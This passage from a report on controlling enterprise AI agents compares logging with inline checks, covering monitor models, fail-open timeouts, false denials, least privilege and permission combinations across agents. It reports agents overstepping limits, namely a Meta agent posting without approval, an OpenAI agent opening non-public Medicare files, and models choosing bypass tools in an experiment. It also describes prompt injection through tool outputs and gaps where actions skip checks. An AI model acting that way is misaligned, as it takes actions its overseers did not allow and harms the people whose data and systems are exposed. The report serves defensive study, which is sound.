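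Designers also disagree about what the second model should read. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the tool calls, but withholds tool outputs and the agent's text. An agent's explanation could lead the second model to a bad decision, and an attacker's instructions usually arrive in tool outputs. When Anthropic included both, the second model performed worse on the test of overeager actions. Copilot Studio's hook can pass on the agent's reasoning and earlier tool outputs, and AgentBouncer also gives its model the agent's reasoning. This extra context can show where a bank account number came from, but it may also expose the second model to an attacker's text.

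In the accounts example, an incoming invoice triggers the agent, so Anthropic's design may have no user message to compare with the proposed draft. The company would have to supply the agent's standing instructions instead.

AgentBouncer first handles system calls by reusing earlier verdicts and applying fixed rules. Its second model judges only the calls that these don't settle, based on how necessary each call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary a call appears, the more confident the model must be that the call is safe.

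Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with ordinary programming tasks. Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 10.59% when the defence AgentBouncer was used. In runs without attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as without it (72.94% against 71.47%). A competing defence stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only about 1% of its tasks. The two defences would have looked equally good if only the share of attacks stopped had been reported.

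The check added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each harmless task. For 10,000 tasks a month, that comes to $36 and about 130 hours of waiting, so the delay is likely to matter more than the price. The closest existing defence added 4.5 times as much delay and 9.6 times as much cost.

### How long a verdict takes

Several other papers from 2026 measure delay. *AgentWall* applies fixed rules to agents on a personal computer, and *ActPlane* enforces rules in the operating system. *Persona-Execution Separation* times the approval check separately from the writing of the audit record. *Authenticated Workflows* and *Agent-Sentry* each measure the delay from both fixed checks and a second model. In *VIGIL*, a model translates written instructions into a form that a logic program can check.

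| Paper | Fixed checks | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall* | 0.2 ms per decision on average | |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | 1.27 ms for approval, 6.34 ms for the audit record (medians) | |
| *ActPlane* | 1.9% to 8.4% longer running time | |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Under 1 ms per local tool call | 150 to 500 ms per check |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Under 10 ms per run | 1.2 s per judgement |
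| *VIGIL* | | 4.38 s per run |

The papers used different machines and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the columns is much larger. A fixed check takes at most a few milliseconds, which is negligible when the model needs seconds to choose its next step. A model-based check can take about as long as the step it checks. In *VIGIL*, the single model call accounts for 92.5% of the delay.

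The figures for fixed rules may also be somewhat too favorable. *ActPlane*'s measurements come from runs in which no rule matched, so they leave out the work of handling a denial. *AgentWall*'s average comes from a short list of test commands, and the check wrongly denied one of them, a deletion that it should have held for approval.

A system can keep the average delay low by rarely using its second model. *Agent-Sentry* sends 3.1% of its decisions to that model. A run contains two decisions on average. Sending both to the model would add 2.4 seconds, but the average delay is 0.073 seconds. Almost no decision takes close to that average, because most take milliseconds and a few take more than a second.

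### How often a check blocks legitimate work

Published false-denial rates vary widely, but the papers count different things. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that were denied. Joos and Pradel report that 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed, which can miss system calls that AgentBouncer wrongly denied if the tool call still succeeded. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work on formal monitors, which compare an agent's recorded actions with precise rules. In that work, the monitors raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

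If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and the errors are independent, a run of 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false denial (1 − 0.996^100). A rate of 0.4% per action can therefore cause about as much disruption as a rate of 29.3% per run.

A rate of false denials that is tolerable in one system may be too high in another, because systems respond to denials differently. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the denial and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over, or the program ends if nobody is there. In Copilot Studio, a block ends the agent's processing, so an accounts agent would leave the invoice unfinished until someone noticed.

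### When no verdict arrives

If the checking service crashes, loses its connection or replies too late, the check either fails open, meaning the action proceeds anyway, or fails closed, meaning the action stops.

By default, Copilot Studio runs a tool if the service checking the action does not respond within one second, but an administrator can choose to block it instead. Microsoft's documentation is not entirely consistent about whether this choice applies to timeouts. Its description of the setting includes services that do not respond in time, and CrowdStrike also says the administrator's choice applies after one second. But a note on the same Microsoft page says the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, without mentioning the setting. The note may describe only the default. A company that relies on blocking can check by connecting a test service that replies after two seconds.

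The time limit also affects which checks are practical. *Agent-Sentry*'s second model takes 1.2 seconds on average, so behind this hook a typical judgement would arrive after the tool had started. The model presumably receives the actions that the fixed checks could not settle, so the most doubtful actions would go through unchecked. The faster models in *Authenticated Workflows* would fit within the limit.

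Oswal and Cadeddu argue for failing closed, which means blocking an agent's actions when the check on them is unavailable. In their view, a check that fails open gives guarantees only when nothing is wrong, which is when a company needs them least. They accept that an outage of the policy service then stops every agent that depends on it. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a company has to decide whether its agents should stop for those minutes or act without a check.

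The accounts agent can fail closed, because an invoice due in three weeks can wait 43 minutes. An agent that answers customers in a live chat cannot wait that long, though a company might still want its refunds to fail closed. Ideally, the setting would depend on the action. Copilot Studio applies it to a whole environment, which is a separate area for agents and their data, so agents with different needs would have to be in different environments.

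### What has to be true for a block to work

An inline check stops a harmful action only if the action passes through the check, the policy covers it, and the check receives enough information to detect the harm.

Even products with an inline check let some actions bypass it. *Persona-Execution Separation* tests a product whose agents can carry out individual tasks or follow a standard procedure. Tool calls within a standard procedure never reach the approval check. Copilot Studio's hook skips "classic" agents, which do not use a model to plan their steps. Such exceptions may be deliberate, but a company has to know about them, so it makes sense to note in each agent's inventory entry which check covers that agent.

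A final rule that denies everything else, like rule 6, blocks tools that nobody anticipated, but it does not stop the agent from misusing a permitted tool. The accounts policy limits the amount of a single draft but not the total for a day, so many smaller wrong drafts would pass. Similarly, an agent may combine several harmless records into something it should not know. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task requires.

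Some harm only becomes visible across several steps. An agent's job may include reading confidential files and sending e-mails, but not e-mailing a confidential file's contents to a stranger. A check that evaluates each call separately may allow both the read and the e-mail. To catch the combination, the check has to record what the agent has read and track where that information goes.

In other cases, nothing that reaches the check reveals the harm. Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank account in the database a week before the invoice arrives. The account on the invoice now matches the one on file, so rule 5 allows the draft. The person who approves the payment sees the same match, and would have to call the supplier on a phone number from an older, trusted record to discover the fraud.

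## When logs suffice and when blocking is needed

A company that runs the accounts agent could review the agent's logs every morning, which finds mistakes late, or check every action before allowing it, which stops some legitimate work. Which problem is worse depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action.

### The argument for blocking

People who favour blocking usually reason like this:

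1. An agent acts faster than people respond.
2. Nobody can undo some of its actions.
3. A log entry arrives after the action.
4. So a company with only logs will sometimes learn of damage it can no longer repair, and it needs a check before the action to prevent this.

Obsidian Security, which sells inline enforcement, gives the example of an administrator who builds an agent that runs with the administrator's access to customer records. A colleague without that access asks the agent for data on restricted accounts and gets it. By the time the log entry appears, the colleague has already read the data.

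A response to a log alert doesn't have to wait for a person. A SIEM can revoke an agent's OAuth grant as soon as a rule matches, so the only remaining delay is in the log itself, often an hour or more for mailbox records. However, Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session, and the agent may keep working until they do.

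An agent's speed also matters less when a slower step follows. The accounts agent can draft fifty wrong payments in a minute, but no money moves until someone in finance approves them.

Some actions can't be undone, but the company partly decides which ones. Depending on the database, a deleted record may be lost permanently or recoverable for thirty days. A payment can go out immediately or wait for an evening batch. Adding a recycle bin or a delay is often easier than building a check that recognises bad deletions and bad payments. Disclosure is the main exception, because it can't be reversed once an outsider has read the file.

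The third premise is true, since log entries arrive after the actions they record. But the conclusion follows only if the damage is complete by then, and some damage builds up over several steps. In the Drift theft, an alert on the attacker's first login could have prevented the export that came days later. When the damage is a single payment to the wrong account, there is no earlier step to trigger an alert.

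The argument also assumes that the check would recognise the harmful action. An incident at Meta shows how this can fail.

### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, as The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports.

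Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, Sev 1, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that other security issues reportedly contributed to the severity.

Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." This slightly understates the agent's part, since posting on a forum is an action, and an inline check could have held the post for the engineer to read first. The engineer might still have approved it.

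A check on the agent's tool calls could not have stopped the step that exposed the data, because a person took that step. An alert on changes in access to the data would have covered that step no matter who took it. Such an alert monitors the data, so it works even if nobody knows an agent was involved.

The data was exposed for two hours, which includes both the time before anyone noticed and the time it took to fix the problem. The reports do not give separate figures for each. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that the agent exposed the data for two hours "before it was caught". That wording treats the whole period as detection delay and leaves out the employee who acted on the advice.

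### From access to notification in the Medicare case

The delay was far longer when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics to answer research questions, including one about government spending on medicines. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

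Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from e-mails and text messages that the government presented to parliament. Services Australia, the agency in the table, runs Medicare.

| Australian Eastern time, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent opens non-public files on the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
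| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team finds the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September, 18:00 | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. The two dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in California.

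OpenAI could trace the access in its own records, but it only began reviewing earlier runs after its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July. Most of the first 54 days therefore passed before anyone searched. Searching later is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day and using around 7,000 dedicated processors to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

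Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its e-mail. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. Faster monitoring would not have shortened this delay. OpenAI then sent the e-mail to an address for security tips from the public, where it waited for a day and a half.

The agency's own monitoring seems to have offered little protection. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail.

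The first account of what the agent had done was also incomplete, which shows that a company may need several attempts to interpret even its own records. The e-mail of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved.

Blocking would have been difficult here. The task called for research on government statistics, so a simple list of permitted websites might well have included the portal. A useful check would have had to distinguish reading a published page from going further on the same site. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government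 of another incident within 48 hours.

### The argument for starting with logs

The opposing argument also has three premises: a company cannot route an agent through a check if it doesn't know the agent exists, it already has the logs, and reading them doesn't slow down agents that work properly. The conclusion is that a company should start with logs and add checks later, if at all.

Even Obsidian Security, which sells enforcement, advises customers to list their agents and monitor them before blocking anything, because a company that blocks too early may stop workflows it did not know about.

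However, checks can also run in the systems an agent uses. For example, a database can limit every account to 100 supplier records an hour, including accounts used by unregistered agents. The database has little information about an agent's task, so it can only enforce simple rules. Logs can also lack information about the agent. If an unknown agent uses Maria Lopez's account, the logs show its actions as Maria's.

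Not all companies already have complete records of what their agents do. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations in the Cequence and EMA survey could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. Even when records exist, they can go unread for weeks, as in the Medicare case.

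Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the difficulty of thorough monitoring with a bank that uses agents to verify new customers' identities and credit histories. The bank would have to pay for storage, and other companies would hold parts of the record. When software flags a possible violation, someone has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as the ability to sort security alerts.

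The claim about speed is correct, because an agent never waits for a log. But delay is usually the smaller drawback of an inline check, as the next example shows.

### Comparing delay with false denials

Suppose an agent starts reading customer records it has no reason to read, at 30 records a minute. The number it reads depends on how long the company takes to stop it.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Records read |
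|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 |
| 15 minutes | 450 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |
| 8 hours | 14,400 |
| 24 hours | 43,200 |

Now suppose the company puts an inline check in front of all its agents, which make 200,000 calls a day, nearly all of them legitimate. If the check wrongly denies 0.5% of the legitimate calls, it stops about 1,000 legitimate actions a day. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, it adds about 2.8 hours of waiting a day across all the agents, but delays no single call by more than 50 milliseconds.

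False denials take up much more time than the checks themselves. If an employee needs three minutes to sort out each one, 1,000 false denials a day take 50 hours, which is full-time work for six or seven people. Cutting the false-denial rate to a tenth would save 45 of those hours, while making the check ten times as fast would save two and a half hours of machine time. Some agents can finish a task another way after a denial, which reduces the time lost.

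The check also might not stop the agent that reads 30 records a minute, because each read may look legitimate on its own. A limit of 100 records an hour would stop that agent after three minutes and twenty seconds. An agent that reads 40 records a day would normally stay under the limit, so this rule would cause few false denials.

### How reversibility changes the choice

How serious the harm is in the example of the 1,800 records depends on whether it can be undone. If the agent only put the wrong label on each record, an administrator could restore them all from the change history, but no one could undo the disclosure if the agent sent the records to an outside address.

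A rough calculation can include this difference. Suppose one of the company's agents takes a harmful action once a month and causes 100,000 euros of damage. The inline check catches 90% of such actions. Each false denial costs 2 euros, or three minutes of work at 40 euros an hour.

A check on every call then wrongly denies 30,000 actions in a 30-day month, which costs 60,000 euros. If the company checks only the riskiest 1% of calls, such as payments and messages to outsiders, the same false-denial rate means 300 wrongly denied actions and a cost of 600 euros. This comparison is valid only if the harmful action is among that 1%.

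The check's benefit is only the damage it prevents that the company could not have repaired after a log alert. If half the damage is irreparable, for example, the average benefit is 90% of 50,000 euros, or 45,000 euros a month.

| Share of the damage beyond repair | Benefit of a check per month | Logs or a check on every call? | Logs or a check on the riskiest 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €90 | Logs | Logs |
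| 10% | €9,000 | Logs | Check |
| 50% | €45,000 | Logs | Check |
| 100% | €90,000 | Check | Check |

With these numbers, checking every call is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the damage can't be repaired, while checking just the riskiest 1% of calls is worthwhile once about 0.7% of the damage can't be repaired. Choosing which calls to check therefore matters more here than choosing between logs and blocking for the whole company.

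The calculation leaves out the cost of the check and the time people spend on false alerts from logs. It also spreads a rare loss into a monthly average, which is wrong for a loss that could close the company. The least certain number is how often agents take harmful actions, because a company that has never looked for such actions does not know their frequency.

A company can measure the false-denial rate before it blocks anything. Obsidian Security recommends a "shadow mode", in which the check evaluates real traffic but only logs its decisions. In the example, one day in shadow mode would record about 1,000 false denials. Shadow mode is much less useful for measuring how many harmful actions the check would catch. At one harmful action a month, collecting enough cases would take years, so the company also has to submit test actions that the check should deny.

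### How quickly companies say they can respond

Four surveys, including Salt Security's and Aembit's, asked companies about detection and response, and each was sponsored by a company that sells a remedy. EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence. Help Net Security's article on the survey from Delinea, which sells identity security, does not give the number of respondents.

| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
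|---|---|---|
| Cequence | They can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means | 32% |
| Cequence | They evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action | 34.2% |
| Delinea | They check AI access against policy in real time | About 51% |
| Delinea | They detected the latest out-of-scope access as it happened | Under 20% |
| Salt Security | They can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% |
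| Aembit | They use runtime checks or validations for high-impact actions | 32% |

Most of Cequence's other respondents would need hours, but 8% of the sample would notice the action only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after measurable damage. These figures are respondents' own estimates. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that the sample also included organisations still evaluating agents, so some may never have had to stop one.

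Answers to Delinea's question about the most recent case are better evidence because they describe something that happened. Many respondents said detection took a day or longer. At 30 records a minute, an agent can read 43,200 records in a day.

About half of Delinea's respondents check access in real time, but fewer than a fifth detected the latest case as it happened. One reason may be that the checks cover only some systems. Respondents reported the least enforcement in software build pipelines and Kubernetes environments, where coding agents may be able to change applications. A successful check also prevents the access, so the cases respondents reported are mostly ones that got past a check or never reached one.

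The survey questions about runtime checks are ambiguous. IT Brew reports that in Cequence's survey, 37.6% said they evaluate authorisation in periodic policy reviews and 21.3% said they rely on standing permissions. But a database also enforces standing permissions on every query, so someone at a company with ordinary database accounts could reasonably have chosen either "at the moment of the action" or "standing permissions".

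Cequence's technical chief, Shreyans Mehta, calls the lack of oversight "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close" in the press release that Global Security Mag published. The same survey partly supports monitoring after the fact. It found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. The action had a measurable impact in 29% of organisations, and 36% caught it before it did damage. SecureWorld and IT Brew both present the 29% as a share of the affected organisations, but 29 and 36 add up to 65, so both figures must be shares of the whole sample. More than half of the affected organisations therefore avoided damage, though the figures don't show whether this was due to logs, inline checks or chance.

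ITPro reports that most of Salt Security's respondents can stop a misbehaving agent only by intervening manually or taking the application offline. Salt's 17.5% is lower than Cequence's 32%, perhaps because Salt asked about automatically stopping any unexpected behaviour in production, while Cequence asked about detecting and containing an action outside a known scope.

For high-impact or sensitive actions, Baron found that 59% of organisations in the Aembit survey use policy-based restrictions, 53% require human approval, and 39% chose "logging and post-action monitoring only". Some of that 39% probably also chose another control, because they protect different agents in different ways. Otherwise, nearly all of the remaining 61% would have to use policy restrictions. Either way, a large minority lets at least some high-impact actions go ahead with only a log.

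The same survey asked how organisations cut off an agent's access.

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Disable the identity the agent uses | 49% |
| Revoke its active session tokens | 49% |
| Shut down the computing environment it runs in | 42% |
| Block further activity through an automated workflow | 37% |
| Change access policies in real time | 33% |
| Manual review and intervention only | 21% |
| No clear mechanism | 7% |

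Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access quickly. Shutting down a computing environment also stops any other work running there, which may make staff hesitate to do it.

When Baron asked respondents what would most help them use more agents safely, 52% chose real-time visibility into agents' actions and 24% chose an immediate off switch. This suggests that many security teams want better monitoring more than faster ways to stop agents. Respondents may also have felt they could already stop an agent but could not tell when they should.

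### Removing credentials before the agent runs

McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Agent Threat Response* that a company should reduce the credentials and systems that agents can reach before choosing between detection and response. An agent that uses a valid API key looks normal until a sequence of actions reveals a problem, and by then it has already used the key.

McDaniel recommends listing agents and MCP servers, finding and fixing exposed credentials, and planting honeytokens, which are fake credentials that set off an alarm when anyone tries to use them. Since no legitimate task needs a honeytoken, it should cause few false alarms. He puts runtime detection after these measures but accepts that companies still need it, for example to notice an agent whose behaviour changes after it reads malicious content.

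McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so his preferred order puts the company's own product before its competitors'. His article also says that 44% of developers' laptops hold more than ten secrets, but its chart shows that the figure comes from machines compromised in one wave of credential theft, and those machines may not have been typical.

His argument still holds for access that an agent never uses. If the accounts agent can send mail but has no legitimate messages to send, removing that permission prevents every harmful message without blocking any legitimate ones. It also makes delays in the logs less important, because the agent can do less damage in an hour.

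The argument is weaker for access the agent needs. The accounts agent has to read suppliers' bank details and draft payments, so it couldn't do its job without those permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen answer critics who would rather constrain agents than monitor them. They write that constraints matter, but that relying on them alone assumes a company can predict what will go wrong.

### Matching the control to the action

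Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring an agent more closely when its job is riskier, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meeting notes. They say engineering budgets currently drive these decisions. To show how much computing this approach can save, they cite Anthropic, which reduced the computing overhead of one kind of real-time check from 23% to about 1%. It runs a check that needs little computing on everything, and a more demanding one only on what the first check flags.

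Another suggestion is to borrow a method from network monitoring, which often records only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate is fine for estimating how busy an agent is, but it would have only a 0.1% chance of recording a particular wrong payment. A company should therefore keep at least a basic record of every action that changes something.

A single agent can take both harmless and dangerous actions, so sorting by agent is only a good start. The accounts agent's supplier lookups need only a log entry, but a fixed rule should stop the agent from creating a draft with an unfamiliar bank account. The table below therefore sorts by action.

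In the table, alerting includes automatically revoking access, and approval means holding the action until a person decides. Every action in the table also needs logging. If a company can't check an action before it runs, alerting is the fallback.

| Kind of action | Example | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record the task needs | Looking up one supplier | There is usually nothing to undo | Logging |
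| Reading unusually many records | 1,800 customer records in an hour | No, if the data leaves the company | Alerting, and blocking above a fixed limit |
| Changing a record that keeps its history | Correcting a supplier's phone number | Yes | Logging, and alerting if there are many changes |
| Preparing something for a person to release | Drafting a payment | Yes, until the release | Logging, and blocking for clear errors such as a different bank account |
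| Giving advice that colleagues may act on | Posting instructions about access to a system | Only until someone follows them | Approval if sensitive data is involved |
| Sending something outside the company | E-mailing a file to a new contact | No | Approval, and blocking for confidential data |
| Moving money | Releasing a payment | Sometimes, if the bank can still recall it | Approval |
| Deleting data | Removing old customer records | Only with a backup | Alerting if a tested backup exists, otherwise blocking |
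| Changing who has access | Giving an account new permissions | The change, but not what someone did with it | Approval for agents that manage access, blocking for all others |
| Using a tool outside the agent's job | The accounts agent sending mail | It depends on the tool | Blocking, or removing the permission |
| Any action by an unknown agent | A forgotten pilot reading a mailbox | It depends on the action | Alerting, and limits at the database or service |

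## What counts as excessive permission, and why agents get it

A company has to find out what its agents need before it removes any permissions, because removing one is harmless only if the agent never needs it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, such as reading a mailbox or deleting a supplier's record. An agent has excessive permissions if it holds more permissions than its task requires.

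### Four sets of permissions

| Set | What it contains | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Everything the agent's credentials allow | The identity system and each application's own accounts |
| Reachable | Everything the agent can cause to happen in practice | No single record, so someone has to trace tools and connections |
| Used | Everything the agent did in a given period | Audit logs |
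| Needed | Everything the agent's job requires | A description of the job, if anyone has written one |

Permissions are excessive when the company has granted them but the agent doesn't need them. Companies usually measure unused permissions instead, because logs record use, but only a person who knows the agent's job can decide which permissions the job requires.

The set of actions an agent can reach may be smaller or larger than the set it was granted. The accounts agent's database login might allow it to delete suppliers, but the agent can't do so if the MCP server offers only a lookup tool. Now suppose the agent can send e-mail, and the company also runs a helpdesk agent that resets passwords when a colleague e-mails it. The accounts agent can then trigger a password reset, although nobody gave it access to the identity system.

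Suppose the accounts agent holds 50 permissions: 12 from the mailbox grant, 37 from the database account and one in the accounting system. It used eight of them in the past 90 days. The head of accounts payable says the job requires ten. The agent needs the other two every January, when it compares the past year's payment totals with the suppliers' tax numbers.

The agent therefore has 42 unused permissions but only 40 excessive ones. If an administrator removes all 42 in July, the agent works normally until January, when the yearly task fails and few people remember the clean-up. A 90-day record covers only about a quarter of the year, so most reviews of this length would miss the task.

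An agent may also use a permission it doesn't need. Suppose one of the eight permissions the agent used is for sending mail, and it answered two suppliers although its job doesn't include writing to them. Then only seven of the permissions it needs appear in the logs. Deleting every unused permission would remove three that the agent needs and keep the mail permission it has already misused.

### Why agents receive more than they need

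Least privilege is the principle that an identity should hold only the access its task requires. The paper on elastic least privilege traces it to a 1975 article by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Companies have struggled to apply it ever since, because working out exactly what each person needs takes longer than granting everything a role might require.

Agents often get excessive permissions because they use a person's account. If Maria Lopez can approve payments and read her team's personnel files, an agent that signs in with her account can do both, even if she only wanted it to sort her email.

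A shared account must have every permission that any program using it needs. If four programs share "svc-finance" and each needs ten permissions that the others don't, the account must have 40. Each program then has 30 too many, but an administrator can't remove any of them without breaking another program, so the company would have to split the account first.

Access can also last too long. The accounts agent needs its two January permissions for perhaps an hour a year. If they stay active between tasks, which is called standing access, anyone who takes over the agent can use them at any time of year.

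OAuth scopes, the named bundles of permissions that an application requests, are often too broad for a single task. Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories. With an older type of access token and the broad "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. Security researchers reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented this.

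However, the assistant's next task might be to fix a program that no longer builds, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that might involve another repository. Nobody knows these tasks when issuing the token. A fixed set of permissions that covers them all is too broad for each one. If the set is narrow, the assistant has to keep requesting more access, and people may approve a broad increase just to get on with their work.

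Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimates how much excess permission remains when a company grants access by role. The test data contained 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, and Noyan gave the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest. Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted total, compared with giving every agent all 15. Adding a prediction of what each task required increased the reduction to 84.4%.

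Much of the difference is access that a department needs for some of its tasks but not for the current one. The 84.4% figure is somewhat too favourable because it includes permissions that the prediction software wrongly removed. At the recommended settings, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

### When the agent needed the access it misused

An investigator can tell excess from misuse by asking whether the accounts agent could have done the same harm with only the ten permissions it needs. E-mailing the supplier list to a stranger would require excess permissions. Drafting a payment to a fraudster's bank account would be misuse, because the agent needs permission to draft payments to do its job.

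Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to communicate externally. The GitHub attack required all three. The accounts agent reads suppliers' bank details and opens invoices from anyone, so it has all three as long as it can send mail. Removing the mail permission, which it doesn't need, takes away its direct way of sending data out.

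Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is stricter because, according to Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege, its third element can be any channel that changes something, even inside the company. Under this rule, the accounts agent has the dangerous combination even though none of its permissions are excessive, since its job is to read strangers' invoices, look up bank details and create drafts. Least privilege can't solve this, which is a good reason to keep having a person approve the payments.

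### How permissions combine across agents

Suppose one agent summarises confidential contracts but can't send anything outside the company. Another writes the customer newsletter and sends it, but can't open contracts. Someone who reviews the agents one at a time would approve both. But if the two agents can exchange messages, a confidential clause could reach every customer.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such combinations before anything goes wrong. These two agents are not among Parisel's examples, but a company could apply the method to them in five steps:

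1. It arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below.
2. It calculates a distance between any two actions: *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1). *D* is the level of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. *F* is between 1 and 2, and is higher for sensitive resources.
3. It looks for places where agents "meet", either because they can exchange messages or because one can write to a resource that the other can read.
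4. For each meeting, it finds the largest distance between the actions involved. If this reaches a threshold set by the company, the model assumes that the first agent can influence the second.
5. It adds the actions of every agent that an agent can influence, directly or through others, to that agent's own actions, and compares the result with company policy.

If the contracts belong to the legal department and the newsletter to operations, the two resources share only the top of the tree, so *D* is 0. With an *F* of 1.75 for very confidential contracts, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. This exceeds the threshold of about 0.22 in Parisel's example, so the model would link the agents. It would report them if the company's policy required confidential contracts and outgoing mail to stay separate.

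The model also searches for agents that can influence their own approval. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent that requests a release can write to the evidence file that a second agent reads before deciding. Both agents stay within the model's limit for a single agent, but the requester can influence the decision. The model also reports the reverse case, where an agent that can approve access also influences the agent that receives it.

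The method can miss a leak if the agents communicate through a shared resource. Suppose the contracts agent saves its summaries in a folder that the newsletter agent reads, and the two can't exchange messages. For shared resources, Parisel measures only the distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read. If the first can write only to that folder and the second can read only from it, the distance is zero. The model therefore doesn't link the agents, although confidential text can pass from the first to the second.

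False alarms are also likely, because in the model every message channel is two-way and influence over an agent gives access to everything that agent can do. Parisel accepts this and presents each result as a reason for a review, without claiming that the agents have done anything wrong.

### How much access goes unused

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) has the largest recent count of unused permissions. Oso sells authorisation software, and the data appear to come from its own customers' applications. Over 90 days, 2.4 million users left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused. On average, each user had 1,500 permissions and used about 60.

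Oso counts a permission as an action on a type of resource. Someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one has used the whole permission, so the 96% understates unused access by leaving out the other 499 records. But it may be too high as a measure of excess permissions, because a 90-day period misses many yearly tasks.

Oso's definition of a user includes services and AI agents, but the report's main finding is about "corporate workers". The figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what an agent might inherit from an employee. It doesn't measure how much agents use their own access.

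The paper on elastic least privilege cites two older figures. Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft publicised it in a post about new features of its identity product. At the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues reported that 99.8% of the 447,000 GitHub workflows they examined were over-privileged. These workflows are scripts that automatically build and test software.

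The two percentages are not comparable, because Microsoft counted permissions and Koishybayev and colleagues counted workflows. A workflow with one surplus permission counts the same toward the 99.8% as one with twenty. Neither figure is specific to agents that use language models.

### What agents do when they have a more powerful tool

Oso argues that unused permissions are riskier when agents hold them than when people do, because agents "routinely check and test all available capabilities". It supports this claim with a single incident. Two experiments provide better evidence and suggest that agents mostly turn to powerful tools after something else has failed.

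In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for each of 544 simulated tasks. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three ordinary tools make the change through the normal personnel process, with validation and an audit log. The other three are more powerful and bypass this process, for example by writing directly to the database. Any of the six can complete the task.

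The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks.

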